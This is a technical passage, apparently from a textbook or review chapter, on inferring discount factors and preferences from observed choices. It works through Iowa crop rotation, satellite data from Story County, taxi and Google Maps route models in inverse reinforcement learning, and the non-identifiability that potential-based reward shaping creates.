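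This argument relies on knowing what buses cost to run, which the replacement records do not show. More years of the same records would give more precise replacement frequencies at each mileage, but patient and myopic explanations would still fit them equally well. The company's repair bills could have distinguished between the two explanations. Without them, an observer needs a situation in which the future changes while today's payoffs stay the same.

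## Crop rotation in Iowa: inferring how far ahead farmers look

Crop rotation comes close to such a situation. A farmer in Iowa who plants corn on a field that grew corn last year earns revenue now but depletes the soil. Soybeans fix nitrogen from the air, which benefits the next crop, so planting them is partly an investment. How often a farmer plants them should depend on the discount factor. The state consists of last year's crop and the current market for both crops, and this year's choice becomes part of next year's state.

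But a farmer who cares only about this year's income may rotate too. Corn planted after corn needs more fertiliser, so soybeans can be the better choice for this year alone after a corn crop. Livingston, Roberts and Zhang (2015), in *Optimal Sequential Plantings of Corn and Soybeans Under Price Uncertainty*, worked out the best policy for a representative acre in Iowa and compared it with simpler ones. They found that always rotating, whatever the prices, is close to optimal, but so are policies with shorter horizons. Regular rotation alone is therefore weak evidence that a farmer values future income.

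### Any discount factor fits

Suppose a farmer plants corn in 40% of the years that follow corn and in 97.5% of the years that follow soybeans. The farmer has a softmax policy with $\sigma=1$, and the observer sets the payoff of soybeans to zero in both states. As in Hotz and Miller's shortcut, the value of a field is the Q-value of soybeans minus the logarithm of the probability of soybeans. Soybeans leave the field in the same condition whatever grew there before, so their Q-value is the same in both states. The difference in value between the two states is then

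$$V(\text{after soybeans})-V(\text{after corn})=\ln0.6-\ln0.025=3.18$$

Planting corn this year therefore costs the farmer $3.18\gamma$ in future value. After corn, the log odds of corn (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of soybeans) are $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, or $-0.41$. They equal the present payoff $u$ of corn after corn minus the future cost, so

$$u=-0.41+3.18\,\gamma$$

If $\gamma$ is 0, corn after corn pays slightly less than soybeans, so the farmer often avoids it. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, corn after corn pays 2.45 more than soybeans, but the farmer often gives up that income for the sake of next year's crop. As with the factory owner, both explanations fit the same choice frequencies, because each state adds one equation and one unknown payoff.

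Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone do not identify the discount factor $\gamma$. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that once the observer fixes the payoff of one action, every $\gamma$ has exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions that reproduces the choice probabilities. Most studies therefore assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99, but studies that estimate $\gamma$ often find lower values (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026, *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*).

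Ji, Rabotyagov and Kling (2014) found that dynamic models of Iowa farmers' crop choices performed better than static ones. This better fit also does not establish how far ahead the farmers look because, as with Zurcher's costs, a static model with unrestricted payoffs would fit just as well.

### Equal payoffs today, different futures

To learn about $\gamma$, the observer has to restrict the payoffs. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, study an exclusion restriction, in which the observer knows two state-action pairs that have the same payoff today but lead to different futures. One of their examples comes from research on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total yearly spending was between \$275 and \$2,510, and then all of the costs up to \$5,726.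 Within the 25% range, a prescription costs the patient the same today however much they have already spent. If patients who are near the \$2,510 limit late in the year buy less, they must be thinking about the higher price to come.

A hypothetical subsidy shows how such a restriction becomes an equation in $\gamma$. In this example, soil has no effect, and corn pays the same this year on two fields, A and B. If the farmer plants corn on field A this year, corn there will earn a bonus next year and incur a levy the year after. Field B has no bonus or levy. Soybeans always have a payoff of zero, and farmers plant them in 30% of ordinary years, 7.4% of bonus years and 82% of levy years.

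Taking minus the logarithms of these frequencies gives 1.2, 2.6 and 0.2. A levy year is therefore worse than an ordinary year by 1. A bonus year is better than an ordinary year by 1.4, minus the discounted cost of the levy that follows, so its net advantage is $1.4-\gamma$. Farmers plant corn on 61% of fields like A and 50% of fields like B, a difference of 0.45 in log odds. Today's payoffs cancel, and the future has to account for the whole difference:

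$$\gamma\,(1.4-\gamma)=0.45$$

This equation has two solutions, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The farmer with $\gamma=0.5$ sees a net advantage of 0.9 and gives it half weight. The farmer with $\gamma=0.9$ gives the levy more weight, so he sees a net advantage of 0.5, but he gives that advantage nearly full weight. The two farmers therefore plant corn on field A equally often.

Abbring and Daljord construct a three-state example with solutions 0.34 and 0.95, so the agent could be either very impatient or quite patient. In general the equation is an infinite series in $\gamma$, but only finitely many solutions lie outside any given neighbourhood of 1. If the initial choice no longer matters after $\rho$ further periods of the reference action (here soybeans), the equation is a polynomial of degree at most $\rho$, so it has at most $\rho$ solutions. The scheme takes two years to finish, so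 its equation is quadratic. Without the levy it would be linear. A second exclusion restriction can also rule out solutions, because the true $\gamma$ must solve both equations.

Harold Zurcher's problem gives a linear equation because a new engine resets the mileage at once. The observer would still have to know two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run, and Abbring and Daljord doubt that this is plausible. For an agent with present bias, whose impatience takes two numbers to describe, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two restrictions.

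An exclusion restriction can be inconsistent with the choices, since the equation may have no solution between 0 and 1. But a false restriction can also produce a plausible answer. If corn on field A pays 0.2 more today, future payoffs account for only 0.25 of the difference in log odds, and the true $\gamma$ is 0.21. An observer who assumes equal payoffs still finds 0.5 and 0.9 as the solutions for $\gamma$.

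### Half a million pixels in Story County

Hao and colleagues use a weaker restriction. They assume only that the payoff of corn after corn, relative to soybeans, does not fall when the corn market improves, and they do not require any two payoffs to be equal. They apply this restriction to satellite records of Story County, Iowa, in which each pixel covers 30 by 30 metres. They keep 583,390 pixels where corn or soybeans grew in every year from 2010 to 2023, and model the choices from 2012 onwards.

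Their market index is the expected revenue per acre from corn after corn, minus both the cost of its ammonia fertiliser and the expected revenue from soybeans. They divide the twelve years into low, medium and high regimes. Combining these three regimes with last year's crop gives six states.

For the county as a whole, these states are not enough to predict the next crop. Farmers planted corn 60% of the time after two years of corn, but only 19% of the time after soybeans followed by corn. Hao and colleagues attribute this to lasting differences between fields and estimate three types of field, each with its own payoffs and discount factor. The table gives their main results and two checks in which they used k-means clustering to group fields with similar planting histories.

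| Type | Share of fields | Corn after corn | Values of γ that fit | First clustering | Second clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotators | 49.5% | 2–5% | none | 0–0.780 | 0–0.828 |
| Partial rotators | 33.1% | 39–43% | 0.681–0.848 | 0–0.954 | 0–0.771 |
| Corn-heavy | 17.5% | 66–83% | not reported | 0–0.551 | 0–0.111 |

The range for partial rotators corresponds to annual interest rates between 18% and 47%, so these farmers would be much less patient than most studies assume. It follows from the same calculation as in the 40% example, done separately for each regime. The present payoff of corn after corn is its log odds plus $\gamma$ times the expected loss of future value:

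| Regime | Corn after corn | Log odds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38.5% | −0.468 | 3.77 |
| Medium | 43.1% | −0.278 | 3.55 |
| High | 41.6% | −0.339 | 3.64 |

The payoff must not fall from low to medium or from medium to high, which requires

$$0.191-0.222\,\gamma\ge0,\qquad -0.061+0.085\,\gamma\ge0$$

The first condition gives an upper bound on how much farmers care about the future. They plant more corn after corn in the medium regime, where the future loss is also smaller. If they cared too much about the future, the smaller loss would more than explain the increase, so the present payoff would have to fall. The second condition gives a lower bound. Farmers plant slightly less corn after corn in the high regime, although market conditions are better for it, and only concern about the larger future loss can explain that.

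These conditions put $\gamma$ between about 0.72 and 0.86. This range uses the choice probabilities printed by Hao and colleagues, which are rounded to three decimals, whereas the published range of 0.681 to 0.848 uses the unrounded ones. Since rounding can move a bound by 0.04, small errors in the data can too. The expected losses also depend on the logarithms of very small probabilities. In the low regime, partial rotators plant soybeans after soybeans only 0.5% of the time, and a few misread pixels could change that frequency considerably.

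The lower bound is the evidence that these farmers look ahead at all, and it comes from a drop of 1.5 percentage points between the medium and high regimes. Each regime covers only about four of the twelve years, and having many pixels does not make up for having few years, because every field in the county faces the same market in the same year. The drop disappears under both clusterings, and $\gamma=0$ fits. Hao and colleagues also estimated the transition probabilities from only 16 yearly changes of regime, so they smoothed the estimates by adding half an observation to each possible change. Without the smoothing, the range for partial rotators is 0.459 to 0.629, which does not overlap with the main result. They give no confidence sets and say that these would be wider than the ranges they report.

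No $\gamma$ satisfies the restriction for the rotators. Hao and colleagues reasonably take this as a failure of the restriction, since these farmers hardly respond to the market. They report no range for the corn-heavy fields, because farmers almost never planted soybeans after soybeans there in the medium regime, so the logarithm of the probability of doing so is close to minus infinity.

### Choices that change from year to year

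*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) infers the discount factor from changes in choices over time instead of from equal payoffs in different states. Suppose a firm rents a machine and must pay a charge if it returns the machine worn. As the end of the contract approaches, the firm may repair the machine more often, even if a repair costs the same every year. The method assumes that payoffs and transition probabilities stay constant over the observed years, that the agent knows those probabilities and discounts exponentially, and that its choices follow the softmax formula. The observer must know or estimate the transition probabilities, but need not know what happens after the last observed year.

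In Liu and Lin's example, the machine is good or worn. A repair lowers the chance of a worn machine next year by 0.2, and without a repair that chance is 0.5 higher for a worn machine than for a good one. Let $L_t$ be the log odds of a repair in year $t$ for a good machine. Comparing two years removes the constant payoffs and leaves

$$L_1-L_2=-0.2\,\gamma\,(v_2-v_3),\qquad L_2-L_3=-0.2\,\gamma\,(v_3-v_4)$$

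where $v_t$ is the value of a worn machine minus that of a good one. With only the first equation, any $\gamma$ would fit, because a suitable change in $v$ could make up for it. Bellman's equation links the two changes:

$$v_2-v_3=(h_2-h_3)+0.5\,\gamma\,(v_3-v_4)$$

Here $h_t$ comes directly from the choice probabilities. It is minus the logarithm of the probability of no repair for a worn machine, less the same quantity for a good one. Substituting for the unknown values gives

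$$L_1-L_2=\gamma\,\big[-0.2\,(h_2-h_3)+0.5\,(L_2-L_3)\big]$$

The probability of repairing a good machine rises from 25.2% to 27.2% and then 33.6% over the three years. For a worn machine it rises from 57.7% to 60.2% and then 67.3%. The left side of the equation is then $-0.1057$ and the bracket is $-0.1321$, so $\gamma$ is 0.80. The name "backward autoregression" refers to the equation expressing an earlier change in behaviour in terms of later ones. Problems with more states may need more years and higher powers of $\gamma$, and can have several solutions.

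Earlier work had also used time in this way, but usually with data that include the final period, when an agent has no future to consider and its choices reveal the payoffs directly. Liu and Lin's method does not need the final period, but it does need a great deal of data. In their hardest simulations, with four states and choices that contain little information about discounting, the typical 95% confidence set from 10,000 simulated agents covered the whole range they searched. With a million agents, it still had a length of 0.74.

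The method cannot improve on the Story County estimates as they stand, because Hao and colleagues assume that each type's choice probabilities depend only on last year's crop and the regime, and stay the same from year to year. Liu and Lin show that every discount factor fits constant choice probabilities.

### If the rotation is only a custom

Suppose that farmers rotate crops without planning, because their parents did, and occasionally deviate for reasons unrelated to the market or the future. A researcher who assumes $\gamma=0.95$ would still obtain precise payoff estimates. For the farmer who plants corn after corn 40% of the time, the researcher would estimate that the payoff from corn after corn is 2.61 higher than the payoff from soybeans, although this farmer has never compared the two.

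With unlimited data on customary farmers, the methods that estimate $\gamma$ could not narrow down its value. These farmers would ignore the subsidy scheme and plant soybeans equally often in ordinary, bonus and levy years, so the equation would reduce to $0=0$. Their choices would not change with the market either, so both Story County conditions would hold for every $\gamma$. Backward autoregressions would also be consistent with every value. In a finite sample, however, chance differences between years could produce a narrow range or an empty one, and neither would measure patience. The rotators' empty range may well have arisen this way.

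Custom is hard to rule out as an explanation for the partial rotators. A strict cycle of two years of corn and one of soybeans does not fit, because it would make the crop of two years ago matter a great deal. If a third of all fields followed that cycle, the typical error from ignoring that crop would be at least 0.23, and with three types, Hao and colleagues find an error of only 0.034. But farmers with a looser habit of repeating corn about two years in five would pass this check. If this habit also shifted slightly between years, for instance because of the weather at planting time, the method could return the published range of 0.681 to 0.848 for farmers who never think about next year's crop.

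Tenants whose leases are about to end would provide better evidence. Suppose the farmer who plants corn after corn 40% of the time is a tenant, and the condition of the field is worth nothing to a tenant once the lease is over. In the final year, a tenant with $\gamma=0.9$ would plant corn after corn 92% of the time, because only the present payoff of 2.45 would count. A tenant who is myopic or follows custom would stay at 40%.

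## Drivers' routes: inferring preferences from imperfect choices

A taxi driver crossing a city chooses a road at every junction, far more often than the farmer, who chooses between two crops once a year. A few months of records cover only a small part of the trips the driver could make. The observer therefore assumes that a driver's preference for a road depends on a few of its features, such as its length and speed limit, and estimates how drivers weigh them. Discounting, which was a difficulty in the farm example, hardly matters here because a trip ends at a known destination, usually within the hour, so the observer can set $\gamma$ to 1.

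Drivers do not follow the optimal policy for any simple cost. In one early study of 102 drivers, only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. An observer who assumed that drivers always minimise travel time would give most of these trips zero probability, the same problem that arises with Zurcher's engine replacements.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) studied 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs carried GPS loggers for twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The researchers discarded trips that were too short, too noisy or went round in circles, which left roughly 9,000. They fitted their model to a fifth of these and tested it on the other 7,403.

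In the model, the state is the road segment the driver is on, and the action is the turn onto the next one. The network has over 300,000 segments and 900,000 permitted turns. The cost of a route is a weighted sum of 22 features: the miles driven, broken down separately by road type, speed class and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The weights are the same for all 25 drivers.

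To find the weights, the researchers used an idea Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Let $f$ be the list of a route's features and $\theta$ the weights, so that the route's cost is $\theta^\top f$. If a model's routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes, they also have the same average cost, whatever $\theta$ is. The model then does as well as the drivers by the drivers' own standard, even if that standard is unknown. This holds only if the features include everything the drivers care about.

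Matching averages does not determine which routes the model should predict. A companion paper by the same group, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both figures by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and drives in circles on that one.

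The researchers excluded such answers with the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a probability distribution, $-\sum P\ln P$, measures how evenly it spreads its probability. Among all distributions over routes that match the drivers' average features $\tilde f$, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, which commits itself to nothing beyond the match. With a multiplier $\theta$ for the features and $\eta$ for the condition that probabilities add up to one, setting the derivative with respect to the probability of route $\zeta$ to zero gives

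$$-\ln P(\zeta)-1-\theta^\top f_\zeta-\eta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta)\propto e^{-\theta^\top f_\zeta}$$

The multipliers are the cost weights. Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and each additional unit of cost divides a route's probability by $e$, or about 2.7.

Roads lead where the map shows, but in most decision problems chance also plays a part, and this formula then goes wrong. Suppose one action costs 1 for certain and another costs 0 or 2 with equal chances. Averaging $e^{-\text{cost}}$ gives the gamble a weight of 0.57 against 0.37 for the certain cost, so the model predicts that the agent will gamble 61% of the time, although the average costs are equal. Rawat and Rust describe the remedy that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010, maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices and not the randomness of the world. For given weights,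 the problem is to maximise the expected discounted sum of $-\theta^\top f$ plus the entropy of the policy in each state. Within one state, that means choosing probabilities $q_a$ to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\big[Q(s,a)-\ln q_a\big]$$

The derivative is zero when $Q(s,a)-\ln q_a$ is the same for every action, so $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. This is a softmax policy with $\sigma=1$, and its Q-values satisfy the soft Bellman equation from Rust's bus model. In the example, both actions have a Q-value of $-1$, so the agent gambles half the time. On a road network, the two versions of maximum entropy agree.

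### The algorithm on a small map

There are far too many routes through Pittsburgh to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, much as value iteration does.

Consider trips from a station to an airport. A river road leads there directly at a cost of 2. A main road costs 1 and leads to a junction, from which two streets, each costing 1, lead to the airport. All three routes therefore cost 2 under the trial weights, but drivers take the river road on half of their trips.

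1. Work backwards. Give the airport a weight of 1. The weight of a road is $e^{-\text{cost}}$ times the weight of the place it leads to, and the weight of a place is the sum over the roads out of it. Each street has a weight of 0.368, so the junction has 0.736. The main road has $0.368\times0.736$, or 0.271, and the river road has 0.135.

2. Divide the weight of each road by the weight of the place where it starts. This gives the probability of taking it. For the river road, it is $0.135/0.406$, or one third.

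3. Work forwards from the station, multiplying probabilities, to find how often the model uses each road. Add up the features of those roads.

4. Compare the result with the drivers' records. Lower the cost of any feature that the model uses too little, raise the cost of any that it uses too much, and return to step 1. Here the model uses the river road on 33% of trips and the drivers on 50%, so its cost must fall.

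The process stops when the river road has the same weight as the main road, at a cost of 1.31. For a deterministic network, the likelihood of the records has a single peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a worse answer.

The sum in step 1 includes routes that loop, so it can be infinite. Suppose a driver can circle the block from a junction in two ways, each with a cost of 0.5. Each extra lap doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by only 0.61, so the total weight of the routes with a given number of laps grows by a factor of about 1.2 with each lap, and the sum is infinite. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the problem by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good routes.

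### Three readings of the same randomness

The derivation shows what an observer should expect, given the average features, but not why a driver with fixed preferences takes different routes on different days. At least three explanations for this variation lead to softmax probabilities.

The first, Rust's, is that each choice is the best one given costs that only the driver sees, such as a queue ahead. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* itself attributes the remaining variation to unobserved influences.

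Alternatively, the driver may like to randomise, and receive a bonus of $\sigma$ times the entropy of the policy. Kang proves that this agent and Rust's have the same Q-values and policy, so we cannot distinguish them using any record of states and actions. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention a more natural interpretation, due to Matějka and McKay, in which entropy represents the cost of learning about the options, but it covers only a single decision.

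The driver may also make mistakes. In the model known as Boltzmann rationality, the driver chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\sigma}$, where $Q^*$ is the Q-value of the ordinary optimal policy. Mistakes that lose more value are therefore rarer. The driver evaluates each action as if they would choose perfectly from then on, despite continuing to make mistakes. Rust objected to this inconsistency, but people may well fail to foresee their own errors. The model does not cover systematic errors, which push choices in one direction.

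In a single choice between two routes, all three explanations imply the same probabilities but different advice. Suppose the routes cost 10 and 11 on average, with $\sigma=1$. The driver then takes the higher-cost route on 27% of trips. If those trips are mistakes, an app that always picks the lower-cost route saves the driver an average of 0.27 per trip. If the driver was responding to conditions that the app can't see, the driver's average cost was 9.69, and following the app raises it by 0.31, to 10. A driver who likes variety also loses 0.31 per trip by following the app.

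When drivers make several choices in sequence, assuming Boltzmann rationality also leads to different inferred costs than assuming maximum entropy. A Boltzmann-rational driver at the station compares the river road with the best route through the junction. If all three routes cost 2, this driver takes the river road half the time, as in the records, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality leaves the river road's cost at 2. An observer who assumes maximum entropy lowers it to 1.31. In Rust's terms, the junction is worth more than either of its streets because the driver can wait to see which one is clear, so the river road must have a lower cost to attract half the traffic.

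### What "nearly 80%" measures

Rawat and Rust write that the taxi model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in the test sample. The original figure, 78.8%, is an average share of distance. For each test trip, Ziebart and colleagues computed the most likely route between the known origin and destination, then measured the share of its distance that matched the driver's actual route. The model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, a measure closer to what "correctly predicting a path" suggests.

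| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum margin method, which builds on Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins, works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. The row for Boltzmann rationality uses the best route under the preferences inferred with that model. Predicting the fastest route, without learning anything from the drivers, already matches most of the distance. Learning from them with maximum entropy adds 6.4 points in distance matched and ten points in nearly complete matches. Only about one point of the gain in distance comes from using maximum entropy instead of Boltzmann rationality.

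*Navigate Like a Cabbie* reports higher figures, 82.6% and 61.0%. That model also used the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports, and had a separate adjustment for each road segment. The researchers also trained it on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the new features may not account for all of the improvement.

The same paper compares inferring costs with copying behaviour. A copying model recorded which way drivers had turned at each junction when heading for each part of the city. Its predicted routes matched about 62% of the drivers' actual routes by distance, a lower share than the fastest route matched. The model had no useful records for many combinations of junction and destination, whereas a cost for motorway miles applies to every trip.

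### A hundred million trips

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same approach to the world's roads. They split two weeks of trips by date, using 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. The road network has about 200 million states, and the features include predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type. Their largest model adds a neural network and a separate adjustment for every permitted turn, bringing it to 360 million parameters. A penalty keeps most of the adjustments at zero.

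They also had a practical reason to infer costs instead of copying drivers. A policy needs separate probabilities for every destination, but a road has the same cost wherever the driver is going. Google can compute the costs once, store them, and find the lowest-cost route with a fast search when someone asks for directions.

Rawat and Rust repeat the paper's summary of the result, a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide. Route quality is the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matches the driver's, and the improvement is relative to a baseline that uses predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and comes from only nine test areas because the researchers had no worldwide data for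 these vehicles. The overlap between the two routes, a more forgiving measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1% for cars worldwide.

The nine test areas also allow a comparison of behavioural models. The table shows exact matches for cars.

| Behavioural model | Linear costs | Largest cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
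| Mixed | 45.5% | 50.3% |

In the mixed model, which Barnes and colleagues invented, the driver chooses randomly for a limited number of steps, as under maximum entropy, and then follows the best route. Ten steps worked best, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing all the options nearby and simplifying beyond that. The evidence for this is thin. The advantage over the next-best model is 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). They call both differences significant, but neither meets the usual 0.05 threshold. Their test is probably conservative, though, because all the models were tested on the same trips.

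A richer description of the roads raises predictive accuracy by almost five points under each of the last three behavioural models, while switching between those models changes it by less than half a point. Even with a hundred million trips, an observer can therefore learn little from predictive accuracy about why drivers' choices vary.

The inferred costs also reflect more than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large bonus for passing the gate. The bonus cancels the map's error, but it would be badly wrong if someone started closing the gate. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation. A driver who follows the app's suggestion without thinking leaves the same record as one who prefers that route, so the model may have learned some of the app's earlier choices.

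### Rewards that no trip can tell apart

Suppose a city charges drivers for every metre they climb and refunds the same amount for every metre they descend. All routes between any two places have the same net climb, so the scheme changes the cost of each by the same amount. It therefore doesn't affect which route drivers choose, and an observer can't tell from the routes whether the scheme exists.

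The general version replaces height with a potential $\Phi$, which can be any bounded function of the state. The new reward adds $\gamma$ times the expected next potential and subtracts the present one:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues studied this change in 1999 and called it potential-based reward shaping. To prove that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, add up the extra terms along any sequence of states:

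$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between $\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ cancel. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes, so the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore falls by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

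A softmax policy does not change either. If $V$ and $Q$ solve the soft Bellman equation for $r$, then subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both gives the solution for $r'$, because

$$r'(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,[V(s')-\Phi(s')]=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

All Q-values in a state fall by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between Q-values. The ordinary Q-values shift in the same way, so Boltzmann-rational behaviour does not change either. On an undiscounted trip, the potential terms add up to the destination's potential minus the origin's, which is the same for every route.

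On a map with three places, the direct road from A to D has a reward of $-3$, and the roads from A to B and from B to D have a reward of $-1$ each. A softmax driver with $\sigma=1$ goes through B on 73% of trips. If B is given a potential of $-5$ and the other places a potential of zero, the reward becomes $-1-5=-6$ for the road from A to B and $-1+5=4$ for the road from B to D. The route through B still totals $-2$, and the driver still takes it 73% of the time.

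Later the city rebuilds the road from A to B so that it runs straight to D, with the same true reward of $-1$. The direct road has a reward of $-3$, so 88% of drivers take the rebuilt one. The observer, using the shaped reward, gives the rebuilt road $-6$ and the direct road $-3$, and predicts that only 5% will take the rebuilt one. Both rewards fitted every earlier trip perfectly because the shaping term's penalty of 5 for entering B was offset when drivers left B. The shaped reward still applies that penalty to the rebuilt road, but drivers no longer pass through B, so nothing offsets it.

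The observer can narrow the prediction by using what they know about roads. If no road can have a positive reward, the potential of B must lie between $-1$ and 1, and the predicted share lies between 73% and 95%. The observer can then be sure that most drivers will use the rebuilt road, but can't be sure of the exact share.

The taxi model's 22 features can represent almost no potentials. A potential must add the same total to any two routes between the same places, and weights per mile or per turn can't do that across a whole city. The model therefore identifies preferences by assuming that these features are enough. If drivers also avoid traffic lights, which the features omit, the weights on road types will absorb some of that dislike and will be misleading in a city where the lights are elsewhere. The Google model has an adjustment for every turn, so it can represent a great many potentials.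 The penalty on adjustments, rather than the trip data, determines which of them the model fits. Adding trips to more destinations would not help, because a potential doesn't affect the choice of route to any destination.

Barnes and colleagues found that costs learned in one region predicted routes less well in another, and attributed this to local preferences. But features missing from the model could produce the same drop even if drivers everywhere had the same preferences.

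### The policy as its own reward

One reward always fits, and an observer can write it down without solving anything:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\sigma\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

To check it, try $V=0$ in every state. The Q-values are then just $\sigma\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, and the soft Bellman equation requires

$$\sigma\ln\sum_a e^{\ln\pi(a\mid s)}=\sigma\ln\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\sigma\ln1=0$$

which is true. The softmax of these Q-values is $\pi$ itself, so the fit is perfect. Since $\sigma\ln\pi=Q-V$ for any softmax agent, $\hat r$ is the true reward after shaping with the agent's own value function as the potential. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, set out the corresponding result for problems with a fixed end: every reward that fits a softmax policy is the logarithm of the policy plus a shaping term.

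On the map with three places, $\hat r$ is $-0.31$ for the road to B, $-1.31$ for the direct road, and zero for the road from B to D, where the driver has no choice. After the rebuilding, it still predicts that 73% of drivers will take the road to B. The check above doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so $\hat r$, which is the copied rule written as a reward, predicts the old behaviour in any new environment that offers the same actions in the same states.

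Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds for estimation too. If the observer considers only rewards that are logarithms of policies, a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning gives the same answer as fitting a policy to the records by maximum likelihood. For rewards that are linear in known features, they also show that with more data the predicted behaviour approaches the best that any candidate reward allows, even if none fits the agent. The remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the number of recorded trajectories. But this result concerns behaviour in the environment where the observer collected the data.

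### A second environment

The rebuilt road would have told the observer something that no number of earlier trips could. Before the change, the log odds of 1 in favour of the route through B determine only a sum:

$$r(AB)+r(BD)-r(AD)=1$$

Afterwards, the first road leads straight to D, and 88% of drivers take it, which gives log odds of 2:

$$r(AB)-r(AD)=2$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $r(BD)=-1$, the true value, which rules out the shaped reward of 4. The level of the other two rewards is still unknown, because every trip from A uses exactly one of those roads and the drivers can't stay at home.

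Cao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021. According to Rawat and Rust, it shows that observing the same agent in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant if the transition probabilities differ enough. Each environment gives one equation for every state and action, with a different value function but the same reward. Eliminating the reward leaves equations that link the two value functions, and if the environments differ enough, these equations leave only a constant undetermined.

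The agent must have the same reward in both environments and must know the new transition probabilities. Drivers who keep to their old route for a month because they have not heard about the rebuilding would seem to dislike the new road.

Without a second environment, the observer can restrict what the reward depends on. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot. A method that learned to imitate the robot's walk failed completely after the experimenters disabled two of the robot's legs. Another method separated the reward from a potential, and the robot used the learned reward to develop a new way of crawling. The proof that this separation works requires that the outcome of each action is certain and that the true reward depends only on the state. Such a reward can't include the effect of a potential, because that effect also depends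 on where the action leads. In economic applications, the reward usually depends on the action as well.

### Predictions that survive

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits the observed choices, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor do not change. A potential lowers the value of both policies by the same amount, which cancels in the difference. On the original map, always going through B is better than always taking the direct road by 1, whether the observer uses the true rewards ($-2$ against $-3$) or the logarithm of the policy ($-0.31$ against $-1.31$). The observer can therefore calculate how much drivers would lose, in units of $\sigma$, from a rule that sent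 them all down the direct road, without knowing the reward for any single road.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the observer can also predict choices from a smaller set of options. If the city closes a road, every reward that fits the old trips implies the same new probabilities, once the observer solves the soft Bellman equation again without that road. The same is true if the city adds a toll, because two rewards that differ by a shaping term still differ by that term after the toll is added to both. With a toll of 1 on the road from A to B, the observer predicts that half of the drivers will go through B, whether she uses the true reward or the logarithm of the policy. She has to know what the toll is worth in the units of the inferred reward, and she can't learn this from the routes alone.

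Predictions for new transition probabilities or a different discount factor generally depend on which set of costs is assumed. This is why the two sets of factory costs gave the same prediction for a higher price but different predictions for a poorer machine.

These results also assume the softmax model. Drivers took the river road on half of their trips to the airport, and maximum entropy and Boltzmann rationality could both fit that exactly. If the city closes one of the two streets beyond the junction, maximum entropy predicts that the river road's share will rise to 67%. Boltzmann rationality predicts that it will stay at 50%, because the best route through the junction is as good as before.

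## A gym membership: agents whose preferences change with time

Someone driving to the airport usually still wants to get there ten minutes into the trip, but people who plan to exercise, save money or give up smoking often want something else when the time comes. If their preferences change in a predictable way, Bellman's equation does not describe what they do, and an observer who assumes it does can infer preferences they never had.

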